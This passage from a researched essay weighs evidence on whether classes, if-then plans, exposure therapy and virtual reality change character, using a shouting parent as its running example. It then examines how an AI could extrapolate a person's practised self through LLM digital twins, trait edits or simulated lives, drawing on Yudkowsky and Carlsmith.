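|---|---|---|
| First experiment: charity class | 52% | 52% |
| First experiment: meat class | 52% | 45% |
| Second experiment: no class | 52% | 53% |
| Second experiment: meat class without film | 50% | 47% |
| Second experiment: meat class with film | 51% | 37% |

So Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong. Few students, if any, became vegetarians, and the change seems to have come from many people eating a little less meat. It didn't appear at one campus restaurant, for which the researchers sent students in the first experiment a voucher. Only a third used it, and in both groups just 10% of those students bought something without meat. The charity class seems to have persuaded nobody to live more simply. If anything, students who took it were less inclined to give up luxuries than those who had discussed meat.

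In the second experiment, students who saw the film and students who didn't changed their opinions by about the same amount, but meat purchases fell 14 points with the film and only 3 points without it. Perhaps the argument alone was enough to change what students thought, but they had to see the animals before they changed much of what they bought. This is only a suggestion, because the figures come from groups of just 56 and 57 students. The fall without the film was barely significant across all purchases and wasn't significant for the larger purchases in the table.

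The researchers could follow the first group for only several weeks, and the pandemic ended their plan to follow the second for a year. They describe an experiment by Jalil and colleagues in which economics students heard about meat's effects on the climate and on health. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of their purchases, then returned almost to its original level by the end of the academic year. But in a larger dataset of more than 100,000 meals, students who had a climate lesson reduced their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of reversal over three years. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, report reductions after short videos, although one of their two studies had only 39 participants. The title of a meta-analysis describes reducing meat consumption as "an unsolved problem". Jan (2025),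 in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, objects that the meta-analysis left out small studies unnecessarily and relied on a good deal of guesswork.

The findings on professors and students conflict less than they seem to. The class reduced meat purchases by 7 points, a difference the survey of professors would usually have missed. The researchers chose meat partly because students' opinions about it were unsettled and anyone who decides to avoid it can do so at the next meal. An ethicist who still eats meat at fifty has heard the arguments many times and has presumably already made any changes they would prompt.

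The experiments with students give much better evidence of cause and effect than the survey does, but only about one habit. The survey covers more of a person's life but doesn't show what caused any of it. Neither helps the parent much. She made up her mind years ago, whereas the class worked on people who were still undecided.

### Plans for a particular moment

She might do better with what psychologists call an "implementation intention", a plan that ties an action to a cue in the form "if this happens, I will do that". Gollwitzer and Brandstätter (1997) gave students two days to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve. Of those who chose a time and place in advance, 71% finished on time, compared with 32% of the others. The usual explanation is that people with such a plan notice the cue more readily and then act without having to decide again.

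Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) averaged 94 tests of these plans and found an effect size of 0.65. The newest large meta-analysis, by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024), covers 642 tests and found average effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether researchers measured thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Plans worked better when people put them in the if-then form, rehearsed them and strongly wanted the result. The parent could meet all three conditions. She could lie in bed, picture the empty space by the door and repeat, "If a shoe is missing, I will kneel down before I speak."

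Some evidence suggests that a plan can affect feelings as well as actions. Schweiger Gallo and colleagues (2009) showed pictures of spiders to people who were afraid of them. Those who had planned "If I see a spider, I will remain calm and relaxed" reported less fear than those who had only resolved not to be frightened. The study was a single session with pictures, and participants rated their own fear. Webb, Sheeran and Luszczynska (2009) found that plans did little for smokers whose habit was already strong, so a plan may also do little for the parent, who has been shouting for years.

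A plan also covers only the cue it specifies. It won't help her on a morning when both shoes are there but one child bites the other. It also leaves her wish to win the argument unchanged, so in Aristotle's terms it would make her more self-controlled but no more patient. The buzzer that stops her when her voice rises has much the same effect. She learns nothing from the buzzer, but a plan might lead to lived practice that she can learn from. If she kneels on ten mornings because she planned to, she will have seen ten times how her son responds. I suspect most of a plan's value for character comes from this practice, though studies of planning seldom last long enough to test it.

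Imagining a good deed can at least make people more willing to do it. Gaesser and Schacter (2014) had people read about strangers in trouble, such as someone locked out of a house. Participants who then pictured themselves helping in a specific place rated themselves more willing to help than those who had done an unrelated task. The more vividly they pictured the scene, the more willing they said they were. But they gave these ratings within minutes, and they were predicting their own behaviour, much like the women who confidently predicted how they would treat the interviewer. Gaesser, Shimura and Cikara (2020) later reported effects on behaviour as well as intentions, which is more encouraging but still not evidence of lasting change.

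### Facing a fear in imagination

Therapists have more experience than anyone else in changing feelings through practice, mostly with fear. In exposure therapy, a patient who fears dogs spends time around one, usually starting at a distance, until the fear subsides. According to a widely held account, she learns from finding that the disaster she expected doesn't happen.

If that is right, imagined dogs should work less well than real ones, because an imagined dog does whatever the patient expects, like the golfer's imagined ball. Wolitzky-Taylor and colleagues (2008) pooled 33 randomised trials of treatments for phobias. At the end of treatment, patients who had faced the real thing were doing better than those who had faced it in imagination, in virtual reality or by other indirect means. At later follow-ups, the difference was no longer significant. Perhaps patients who had lost some of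 their fear in imagination stopped avoiding dogs, and then lost more of it by meeting real ones.

Imagination can sometimes fully substitute for real experience. Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018) gave 68 people mild shocks along with certain sounds until the sounds alone alarmed them. Some participants then heard the sounds many times without a shock, while others only imagined hearing them. Both groups lost their alarm to about the same degree, and a third group, who imagined pleasant sounds from nature, did not. But a tone is easy to imagine accurately and, unlike a four-year-old, can't do anything surprising.

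### Facing it in a headset

A virtual dog can do things the patient doesn't expect, and the results are correspondingly better. Carl and colleagues (2019) pooled 30 randomised trials of virtual exposure with 1,057 patients. The patients improved more than people on a waiting list, with an effect size of 0.90, and about as much as patients who had real exposure.

Most trials rely on questionnaires, but Morina and colleagues (2015) reviewed 14 that tested what patients with phobias could do in real life, such as walk up to a live spider. After virtual treatment, patients did far better on these tests than before, and about as well as patients who had practised on the real thing. This is probably the best evidence that virtual practice can change both a feeling and what someone does about it.

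The parent might use a headset in the same way to get used to screaming. If the sound alarmed her less, she would have a few more seconds to choose her words. But a phobic patient wants to lose a reaction that is almost always mistaken, whereas some of the parent's anger is appropriate. Losing a fear of spiders also doesn't make someone brave, because a brave person still fears what is dangerous and acts well anyway. These trials were not designed to measure that.

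### When a virtual scene feels real

The treatment works even though people in a headset know that the spider isn't there. The philosopher Erick Ramirez has built virtual versions of famous thought experiments with his colleague Scott LaBarge and two students. In *Experiments in Virtual Philosophy*, he argues that people will treat a virtual experience as real, at least while it lasts, if it has enough of two qualities. "Perspectival fidelity" is how closely the view resembles what a person would see in that situation. A score floating in the corner or a narrator's voice reduces it. "Context realism" is how closely the virtual world follows the rules that the user expects of the real one.

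One reader replied to Ramirez with an example. Wearing a headset in a basement, the reader saw a sheer drop from skyscraper scaffolding and couldn't step forward, despite knowing that the floor continued. The parent also has trouble acting on what she knows every morning, though in reverse, which is a reason to hope that a headset could affect her in a way that parenting books don't.

Ramirez also cites a virtual version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter tells participants to give a stranger electric shocks. Slater and colleagues (2006) replaced the stranger with a computer-generated woman. According to Ramirez, about two-thirds of participants complied, as in the original, and many showed real distress. The distress is good evidence that they reacted to her as if she were a person. The compliance is harder to interpret, because someone who knows that nobody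 is getting hurt has a strong reason to continue. So a virtual scene may provoke real feelings but still be a poor test of conduct when the right action depends on whether anyone will suffer.

### Through someone else's eyes

Virtual reality can also put people in another person's position. Herrera and colleagues (2018) used a program in which the user loses a job, sells furniture to pay the rent, is evicted and tries to sleep on a bus. Other participants read a similar story and imagined being its main character. Over the next eight weeks, both groups reported about the same empathy for homeless people, but those who had used the virtual reality headset were more likely to sign a petition supporting them. A second, larger experiment showed the same pattern, and participants who used the headset were also more likely to sign than those who used the same program on an ordinary screen.

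Signing a petition is real behaviour, but it requires almost no effort or sacrifice. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone later gave up a weekend to volunteer or voted for a shelter on their own street.

Reviews disagree about which kind of empathy virtual reality programs improve. Martingano, Herrera and Konrath (2021) combined 43 studies and found that virtual reality increased emotional empathy (sharing or responding to someone's feelings) but not cognitive empathy (working out what someone thinks or feels). Overall, it did no better than cheaper methods such as reading and imagining. An earlier and much smaller meta-analysis by Ventura and colleagues (2020) found nearly the opposite, with gains in perspective-taking but not in empathy. The larger review deserves more trust, but the conflict suggests that the questionnaires don't separate the two kinds of empathy very well.

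If Martingano and colleagues are right, the headset would increase the parent's emotional empathy, but she already feels for her children every evening. She has more trouble with cognitive empathy, such as telling whether the child on the floor is tired or defiant.

### Whether virtual practice could train virtue

Some philosophers are more hopeful than these results seem to warrant, because they are thinking about what the technology could become. In *Empathy training through virtual reality*, Zahiu, Mihailov and Earp (2023) present virtual reality as a form of moral enhancement that avoids John Harris's objection to drugs. A drug might make the parent calmer without giving her any say. In a virtual world, she could still behave badly, think about what happened and decide whether the lesson was a good one. Zahiu and colleagues also think virtual reality could train empathy in ways that ordinary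 moral education can't.

Gabriels and Volkman (2025), in *Living well in extended reality*, start closer to Aristotle, accepting that people gain practical wisdom from experience, not books. They suggest that headsets, touch-sensitive suits and AI chatbots could supply some of that experience. They see the teacher's main task as keeping students thinking critically. AI assistants could help, as long as nobody treats a single exchange with one as an "oracle of truth".

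Both proposals face the problem that little is at stake in a virtual hallway. The parent can take the headset off, and no one will be late for school. The practice can still be useful. Pilots learn to handle engine failure in a simulator, and their skill is generally accepted as real. But the parent also has to deal with her wish to win, and she may not feel it when her opponent is a program, so she could become excellent at virtual mornings simply because they don't tempt her.

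Another problem is that she wouldn't be helping anyone. On Hampson's account, learners come to see what a good action is worth by doing it, as the parent did when her younger child stopped flinching. If a virtual child stops flinching, she knows that nobody is better off. She might still be moved, as people are by novels, and the memory might make her more eager to try with her own son, but she would still have to learn from his response whether the action was worth doing.

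The most serious difficulty is that a simulation depends on its designer. Ramirez describes trying to build the version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save five people is to push someone off a bridge. On paper, the philosopher tells the reader that pushing is possible. In the headset, the team couldn't find a way to make the idea occur to people, and a voice suggesting it would have spoiled the realism. This matters for moral training because, if McDowell is right, much of virtue consists in noticing what a situation calls for. If a program offers the parent three things to say to a screaming child, its designer has already done the noticing for her. A program that offers no options can respond sensibly only to what its designer anticipated without knowing her son.

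Having a person control the character would help, because a person can respond to things no programmer foresaw. Some trainee teachers already practise on virtual pupils voiced and moved by a live actor. The parent's partner, who knows the boy, could play him in the hallway without a headset.

More realism would answer some of these objections, but it could also harm the person using the simulation. Ramirez and LaBarge want their scenes to be as convincing as possible without traumatising anyone. A virtual morning that made the parent as furious as a real one, and then showed her a child's terrified face, might teach her a great deal, but it might also be wrong to put her through it. She would be the only person in the house harmed by the rehearsal, though she might reasonably accept that if it spared her children some of her real anger.

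### How long the changes last

When these methods changed behaviour, the change was close to what people had studied or practised. Students who discussed meat bought less of it, and patients who faced virtual spiders could approach real ones. Researchers rarely tested for wider effects, so nobody knows whether the students also became kinder to their flatmates or the patients bolder at work. Settled character, in Aristotle's sense, would have to show across many situations, including ones that nobody had prepared for.

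The three years of meal records are unusually long for this kind of research. Herrera and colleagues stopped after eight weeks, and experiments on plans often end once it is clear whether people did what they planned. But even the meal records cover only one choice at a canteen counter, where changing is easy.

The closest thing to a test of wider character comes from personality research. Stieger and colleagues (2021) gave 1,523 adults a smartphone app that coached them for three months towards a change they had chosen, such as becoming more organised or less anxious. The app set small tasks to carry out in daily life, so it encouraged lived practice more than it replaced it. Participants said they had changed, and still said so three months after the coaching ended. Friends and relatives also reported change in participants who had wanted to increase a trait, but no significant change in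 those who had wanted to decrease one.

Three months is also a short time to judge someone's character. To test the parent's case properly, researchers would randomly assign families to a class, a headset, coached practice or nothing, then record ordinary mornings for several years, including those after bad nights. They would question the children as well as the parents, and observe how the parents treated people the training hadn't covered. No one seems to have run a study like this for any virtue.

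## Three ways to extrapolate a practised self

Researchers haven't followed parents for years to see how practice changes them. An extrapolation procedure might still work out what this parent would want after two years of learning patience, because it would only have to describe her practised self accurately, without making her patient.

When a reader asks how a machine could extrapolate what people would think if they knew more, Yudkowsky defines the right answer as roughly what a person would think after being given new knowledge, after thinking for a year, or "after growing up for fifty years". The machine then only has to approximate that answer. Similarly, careful counting would give the number of beans in a jar, but someone may get nearly the same number with far less work by weighing the jar.

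A procedure could predict the parent's later wishes from other people's lives, change the temper of a simulated copy of her mind, or simulate her living through two years of mornings.

### Prediction from outside

Predicting from outside requires facts about the parent and records of people who have been through the practice. The procedure finds the people who most resembled her when they started, looks at what they came to want, and adjusts for how she differs from them. Suppose it finds 200 parents who used to shout about as often as she does and then spent two years learning patience. If 150 of them now think some anger is appropriate when one child hurts another, the procedure can start from a 75% chance that she would come to agree. It might raise that figure if she already hates bullying.

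The procedure can be run without first-hand experience of a calm morning, just as a pharmacist can know which drug relieves migraines without having had one. The 200 parents have that experience, and their later wishes already reflect what they learned from it. The procedure also avoids the ideal advisor's problem of having to hold many lives in one mind, because each parent has lived only one life and the procedure only compares their answers.

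Its records may still mislead it, because they cover only the 200 people who finished. If another 200 gave up because staying calm felt false to them, those people might have learned something quite different by carrying on, and the parent may be more like them than like those who finished.

A more basic limit is that there are no records of paths nobody has taken. Many people have become patient, learned the cello or served as soldiers, but nobody has practised patience for 150 years, or after absorbing everything a superhuman machine knows. The procedure could extend a trend, so if parents shout on 80% of mornings at first, 40% after one year and 20% after two, it might estimate 10% after three. But wishes needn't follow a trend. Someone might spend ten years wanting to be calmer and then discover that calm mattered less than she thought. This limit hardly affects the patient parent, but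 it is serious for a procedure meant to predict what people would want if they knew far more than anyone ever has.

### How well language models imitate particular people

Prediction from outside has become easier to test because researchers now build "digital twins" with large language models. They give a model one person's answers to many questions, use it to predict that person's answers to new ones, and compare the predictions with the person's actual answers.

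In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that the twins scored 0.83 on a standard survey of social attitudes when built from the interviews alone, and 0.86 when survey answers were added. Models given only facts such as age and sex scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.80 on personality and 0.66 on games played for money.

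People don't always repeat their own answers two weeks later, so the researchers divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. A score of 0.86 therefore means the twin was 86% as accurate as the person was in repeating their own answers, not that it was right 86% of the time. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which covers more than 2,000 people, reports accuracy both before and after this adjustment. Its twins were 71.72% accurate, which was 87.67% of people's accuracy when they answered again, so the people themselves must have been about 82% accurate.

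These numbers are less impressive when compared with how well a model does without knowing anything about the person. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers on 164 outcomes with those of their digital twins. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were, so a twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins that also gave higher answers.

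| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing (the same instructions for everyone) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 facts such as age, income and religion | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Hundreds of personal answers made the twins hardly more accurate than 14 basic facts did. The answers helped more with telling people apart, but a correlation of 0.197 is still weak. A twin of the parent built this way would mostly be a guess about mothers of her age, income and education. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) similarly warns that a model predicting personality can keep its average error low by staying close to what is typical.

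Park's twins gained more from personal detail, perhaps because interviews reveal things that questionnaires don't. But Peng and colleagues point out that the interview data aren't public, so others can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

The twins also erred in a consistent direction. They varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, showed more knowledge than those people had, and were less accurate where one answer was more socially acceptable than another. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) found that twins avoided many ordinary human biases. In a vaccine scenario where about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, the reported refusal rates for twins ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%. A twin of the parent might therefore be more reasonable than she is even before any extrapolation.

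Better methods do help. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full survey with a representation that picks out the answers relevant to each question, and exact accuracy rose from 0.573 to 0.623 on one set of human answers and from 0.558 to 0.626 on another. Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall, but later models might.

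Another way to check a twin is to ask the person whether it sounds like her. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras*, Yun, Taranova and colleagues (2026) had chatbots answer dilemmas about values in a participant's voice after a month of conversation. Twins based on the conversations reached 77% alignment with participants, compared with 25% for versions with deliberately reversed values. But some participants found the chatbot's explanations so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves. If the parent agreed with a description of her practised self, she might be recognising wishes she already had, or she might have been persuaded to adopt new ones.

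All of this concerns people as they are now. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that the interview study wasn't longitudinal, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) says that existing tests mainly cover answers the researchers held back or known patterns of behaviour. None of these studies asked a twin what its owner would want after years of practice and later checked the answer against what the owner did want.

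The nearest evidence is discouraging. Zhang and Ma used surveys from different stages of the Covid pandemic and included the date and current events in the models' prompts. The models usually recognised this information, but it barely changed the accuracy of their predictions. For whole countries, *ChronoCulture* (2026) found that models often match a population's attitudes at one time but present its culture as nearly static. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) compared four models with decades of survey data. In ten countries whose values had clearly shifted, the models captured a median of 45% to 68% of the change, while in four countries that had changed little, they predicted too much change. If predictions about individuals are also pulled towards the average, a model will underestimate the change in the people whom practice changes most.

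These results show how far present methods fall short, but they don't rule out prediction from outside. Findings about countries may not hold for individual people, and a language model given a questionnaire has much less information than the machine Yudkowsky imagined, which might have a complete readout of someone's brain.

### Editing the trait

A procedure might instead start from a model of the person and a trait she disowns. It weakens that trait in the model, leaves everything else unchanged, and uses the edited model to predict what she would want if the trait were weaker.

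Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. A machine that can read Fred's mind finds that his real motive is hatred and his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The machine predicts that he will give up his belief in celestial beings but will wish more strongly to be free of hatred. When it reduces the hatred in its model of Fred, the edited Fred rejects the killing and is horrified by his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition doesn't include killing Steve.

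The edit is a good test of what a desire depends on, and it doesn't require the parent to live through two years of mornings. If a procedure reduced her anger in a model of her mind and she no longer cared about winning the argument over the shoe, that wish must have come from the anger.

But real practice would have changed more than Fred's hatred. If he had lost it by living next to Steve for five years, he might have learned that Steve has been drinking since his son died, or that Steve really is dangerous and the whole village needs to deal with him. The edited Fred knows neither, so he may have no idea what to do about Steve, even though he gives a sensible answer about whether to kill him.

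The edited parent has the same problem. Like a parent taking a drug that dulls her anger, she is calmer but no better at reading her children. She would probably also still say that her ideal self never gets angry, a mistake that practice would have corrected but that the edit makes more appealing.

The procedure could make more edits, such as making her better at noticing frightened faces and a little angrier when anger is appropriate. But choosing those edits requires knowing how two years of practice would change someone like her. That knowledge could come from predicting the change from outside or from running a simulation, but then the editing would only record the result.

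With a language model, an edit can also change more than intended. Zhang and Ma warn that telling a model a person is 65 may bring in retirement, poor health or a lower income, because these go together in the texts it learned from. Similarly, if someone told the parent's twin that the parent was patient, the twin might also simulate her with more sleep, more money and easier children, and some of the wishes it reported would then come from the extra sleep rather than the patience.

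Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, asks why a wish not to have a desire should defeat the desire itself, when the person wants both. Yudkowsky's answer for Fred is that the wish is Fred's own and would deepen as he grew. He is wary of programmers who would extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, because their preference for compassion is itself a human judgement that the machine should extrapolate too. His answer works for Fred, whose wish is steady, but less well for a lawyer who wishes every Sunday that she cared less about winning and every Monday that she cared more. Yudkowsky calls such inconsistency "muddle", and an edit could remove it only by favouring one of her wishes over the other.

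### Running a simulated life

With a simulated life, no one would have to choose the edits in advance. The modelled parent would spend two years of mornings with the modelled children and then be asked what she wants.

This method could deal with the problem of order, because each morning would happen to someone the earlier ones had already changed. It could also produce lessons nobody put in, like the one about anger, and explore paths nobody has taken.

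Simulating lived experience might even bring people closer together. *CEV*, a forum post about coherent extrapolated volition, observes that a Marxist and a libertarian may treat their neighbours in much the same way but would design opposite universes, because their large ideals have never been tested in practice. The post concludes that extrapolating people further makes agreement harder. A reply, apparently by Yudkowsky, says that the extrapolation should mostly take people through "particular, concrete, lived-in scenarios". Another commenter thinks that living among others quickly makes people behave alike but changes their values much more slowly. If both are right, a simulation would need to run for a long time before people's values became more alike.

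All these advantages depend on the accuracy of the simulation. A simple learning rule shows why running it for longer can't make up for a mistake. Let V be how worthwhile it seems to the parent to kneel down before she speaks, from 0 to 1, and let r be how well it turns out on a particular morning. After each attempt, she moves V a tenth of the way towards r:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

She starts at V = 0. If kneeling really works and r is always 1, V rises to 0.1 after one morning, 0.19 after two and 0.88 after 20. If the simulated boy responds to kneeling less than the real one does, so that r is 0.6, the modelled parent reaches 0.53 after 20 mornings. More practice takes her closer to 0.6 but never past it. The real parent would approach 1, so the gap between them grows from 0.35 after 20 mornings to about 0.40 after 50.

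An error like this can reverse the advice. If the parent values shouting at 0.7 because it gets the shoe on, real practice would lead her to prefer kneeling from the twelfth morning, but the model would predict that she never does. The procedure's result would then be that her practised self wants to shout.

The rule also treats r as a fact about the boy, but r depends partly on what the parent notices. Suppose that for the first ten mornings she sees only that the shoe went on slowly, and r is 0.3. Then she starts to notice that her son has stopped flinching, and r becomes 1. By the twentieth morning V is 0.72. A simulation that kept r at 0.3 would put V at 0.26. To get V right, the simulation has to model how practice changes what she can appreciate, which is what the procedure was meant to discover.

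The parent would discover a large error by comparing a few weeks of real mornings with the simulation's predictions. That would take some lived practice, though far less than two years, and it wouldn't work for paths that nobody can yet try.

### A simulation that might be a person

Adding detail can make a simulation more accurate, but a reader asks Yudkowsky what would happen if a machine couldn't model people without creating a simulation that was itself a person. He replies that people already imagine others, at least roughly, without creating anyone, and that perfect prediction is impossible. If the machine could use only simulations that can't experience anything, it might predict individuals less well but still predict humanity as a whole. For example, it might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposal.

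This may be enough for Yudkowsky's purpose, which is to find emergency measures that most people would support. He stresses that the machine extrapolates a population and doesn't need the best decision for any one individual. But the parent can't use the average of billions of people to learn what her own practised self would want.

He also sees a danger in banning sentient simulations. The ban might systematically bias the results, stop the extrapolation from getting started, or block particular moral questions, such as what counts as a sentient simulation. He offers no solution and tells the reader to ask again in a year.

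Suppose the machine leaves out whatever it predicts would make the modelled parent feel anything. It could still represent her learning that bad nights cause most of her outbursts, but it might not represent what happens to her when a child who used to avoid her falls asleep on her shoulder. It would then describe a parent changed by information but not by feeling, which would bias its results towards those of reflection alone.

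So a thin simulation may miss what practice produces, while a rich one may contain someone who is living through the practice. If it does, somebody else goes through the two years of mornings, and modelled children get shouted at. The simulation would also have to be run many times to find out how much the result depends on chance. A thousand two-year runs to learn about one woman's temper would put the simulated family through 2,000 years of a mother's life and, with two children, 4,000 years of childhood.

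Carlsmith sometimes imagines consulting a ghost version of himself that can change events and play out alternative histories. He stipulates that "somehow" nothing the ghost does has any moral significance. Anyone who built a real procedure would have to find out whether anything it did had moral significance.

A simulation might be detailed enough to predict the parent and still too simple to feel anything, just as a novelist can often say how a character will take bad news without anyone feeling grief. For familiar kinds of practice, such a simulation could include the effects that feelings have been observed to have on real people. If parents usually become more attentive after a child starts to trust them, the procedure can make the modelled parent more attentive without reproducing the experience that causes it. The dilemma is much harder to avoid for practices that nobody has tried,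 because nobody has measured their effects. A simulation would also be most useful for these practices, since there is no evidence for predicting their effects from outside.

### Choosing which practice to extrapolate

All three methods need someone to specify which practice to extrapolate. Two years with a parenting coach, two years of meditation and two years in the army would produce different people. Even the same experiences may produce different people if they come in a different order. In Carlsmith's example, you meet a young doctor called Suzy who admires the Stoics. Her training takes you both to Delaware, where you read Seneca and make libertarian friends. If you had met someone else first, you might have read the same books later and taken them differently. The parent might see her son's new calm as obedience if she had just read a book on discipline, or as trust if she had just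 talked to a child therapist, and her view would affect what she tried the next morning.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". If a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, a good procedure reports the 30%. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the parent ends up valuing brief anger in 600, wanting never to be angry in 300, and losing most of her interest in family life in 100. The procedure should report that whole range. Yudkowsky also suggests that such distant or uncertain selves should have more power to warn than to instruct, though later in the essay he treats his rules about influence as optional. The 100 runs might be a good reason to warn her about something in the course, but not to push her towards leaving home.

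We can't rely on the ideal self to choose the best practice, because the choice of practice determines who the ideal self is. Carlsmith compares doing so to saying that the best voting procedure is the one that the best voting procedure would select. A self's approval of whatever produced it is not enough to settle the choice either, because the meditator will probably approve of meditation and the officer will probably approve of the army. Carlsmith adds that someone who brainwashed you into caring only about paperclips could probably make you grateful for that too.

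Yudkowsky addresses the same circularity when a reader suggests that the machine should follow the wisest people. He replies that the machine can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgement. It can't start by asking how you would define wisdom if you were wiser, just as it can't ask how you would define an invented word, "flongy", if you were flongier. The extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self", first asking what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then asking the resulting self to improve that definition.

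The parent could climb in this way by using what she knows now, or could easily learn, to choose one month of practice. The person she is at the end of that month would then choose the next. A commenter under Carlsmith's essay similarly recommends small steps, with the self at each step approving the next, but expects this to work best for the most obvious and urgent faults and to leave the hard questions for later.

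Extrapolating in small steps avoids the circularity, since the first step depends only on the parent as she is now, but the outcomes can still vary widely. With two courses to choose between each month, two years contain more than 16 million possible paths, and she could reach the monastery by 24 steps that each seemed reasonable to her when she took it. Requiring every step to be acceptable to her present self as well would keep her out of the monastery, but it might also rule out a lesson she would have been glad to learn.

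More checking doesn't settle the matter either, because the checking has to stop somewhere and no fact about the world determines where. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as whatever ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies checking every step. He then wonders why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

One hope is that most of the paths lead to selves who agree on what matters. Carlsmith doubts that any of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or spend his resources on eating bricks, so he can call these mistakes without deciding which self is right. Nearly all the parent's practised selves would probably want her children not to be afraid of her, whatever they thought about anger. A procedure could assign high confidence to that conclusion and leave the rest open.

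Carlsmith concludes that people can't settle who to be by finding out who they would become. He thinks they partly create themselves by choosing. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to.

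That fits the parent's situation fairly well. When she kneels down on the first morning, she is starting to become someone who does not yet exist, so no procedure could have found that person. But she can still be wrong about how to become who she wants to be. If she chose a course that kept her calm by teaching her to care less about her children, she would have failed by the standard she began with, and she could have learned this in advance from a reasonably good prediction.
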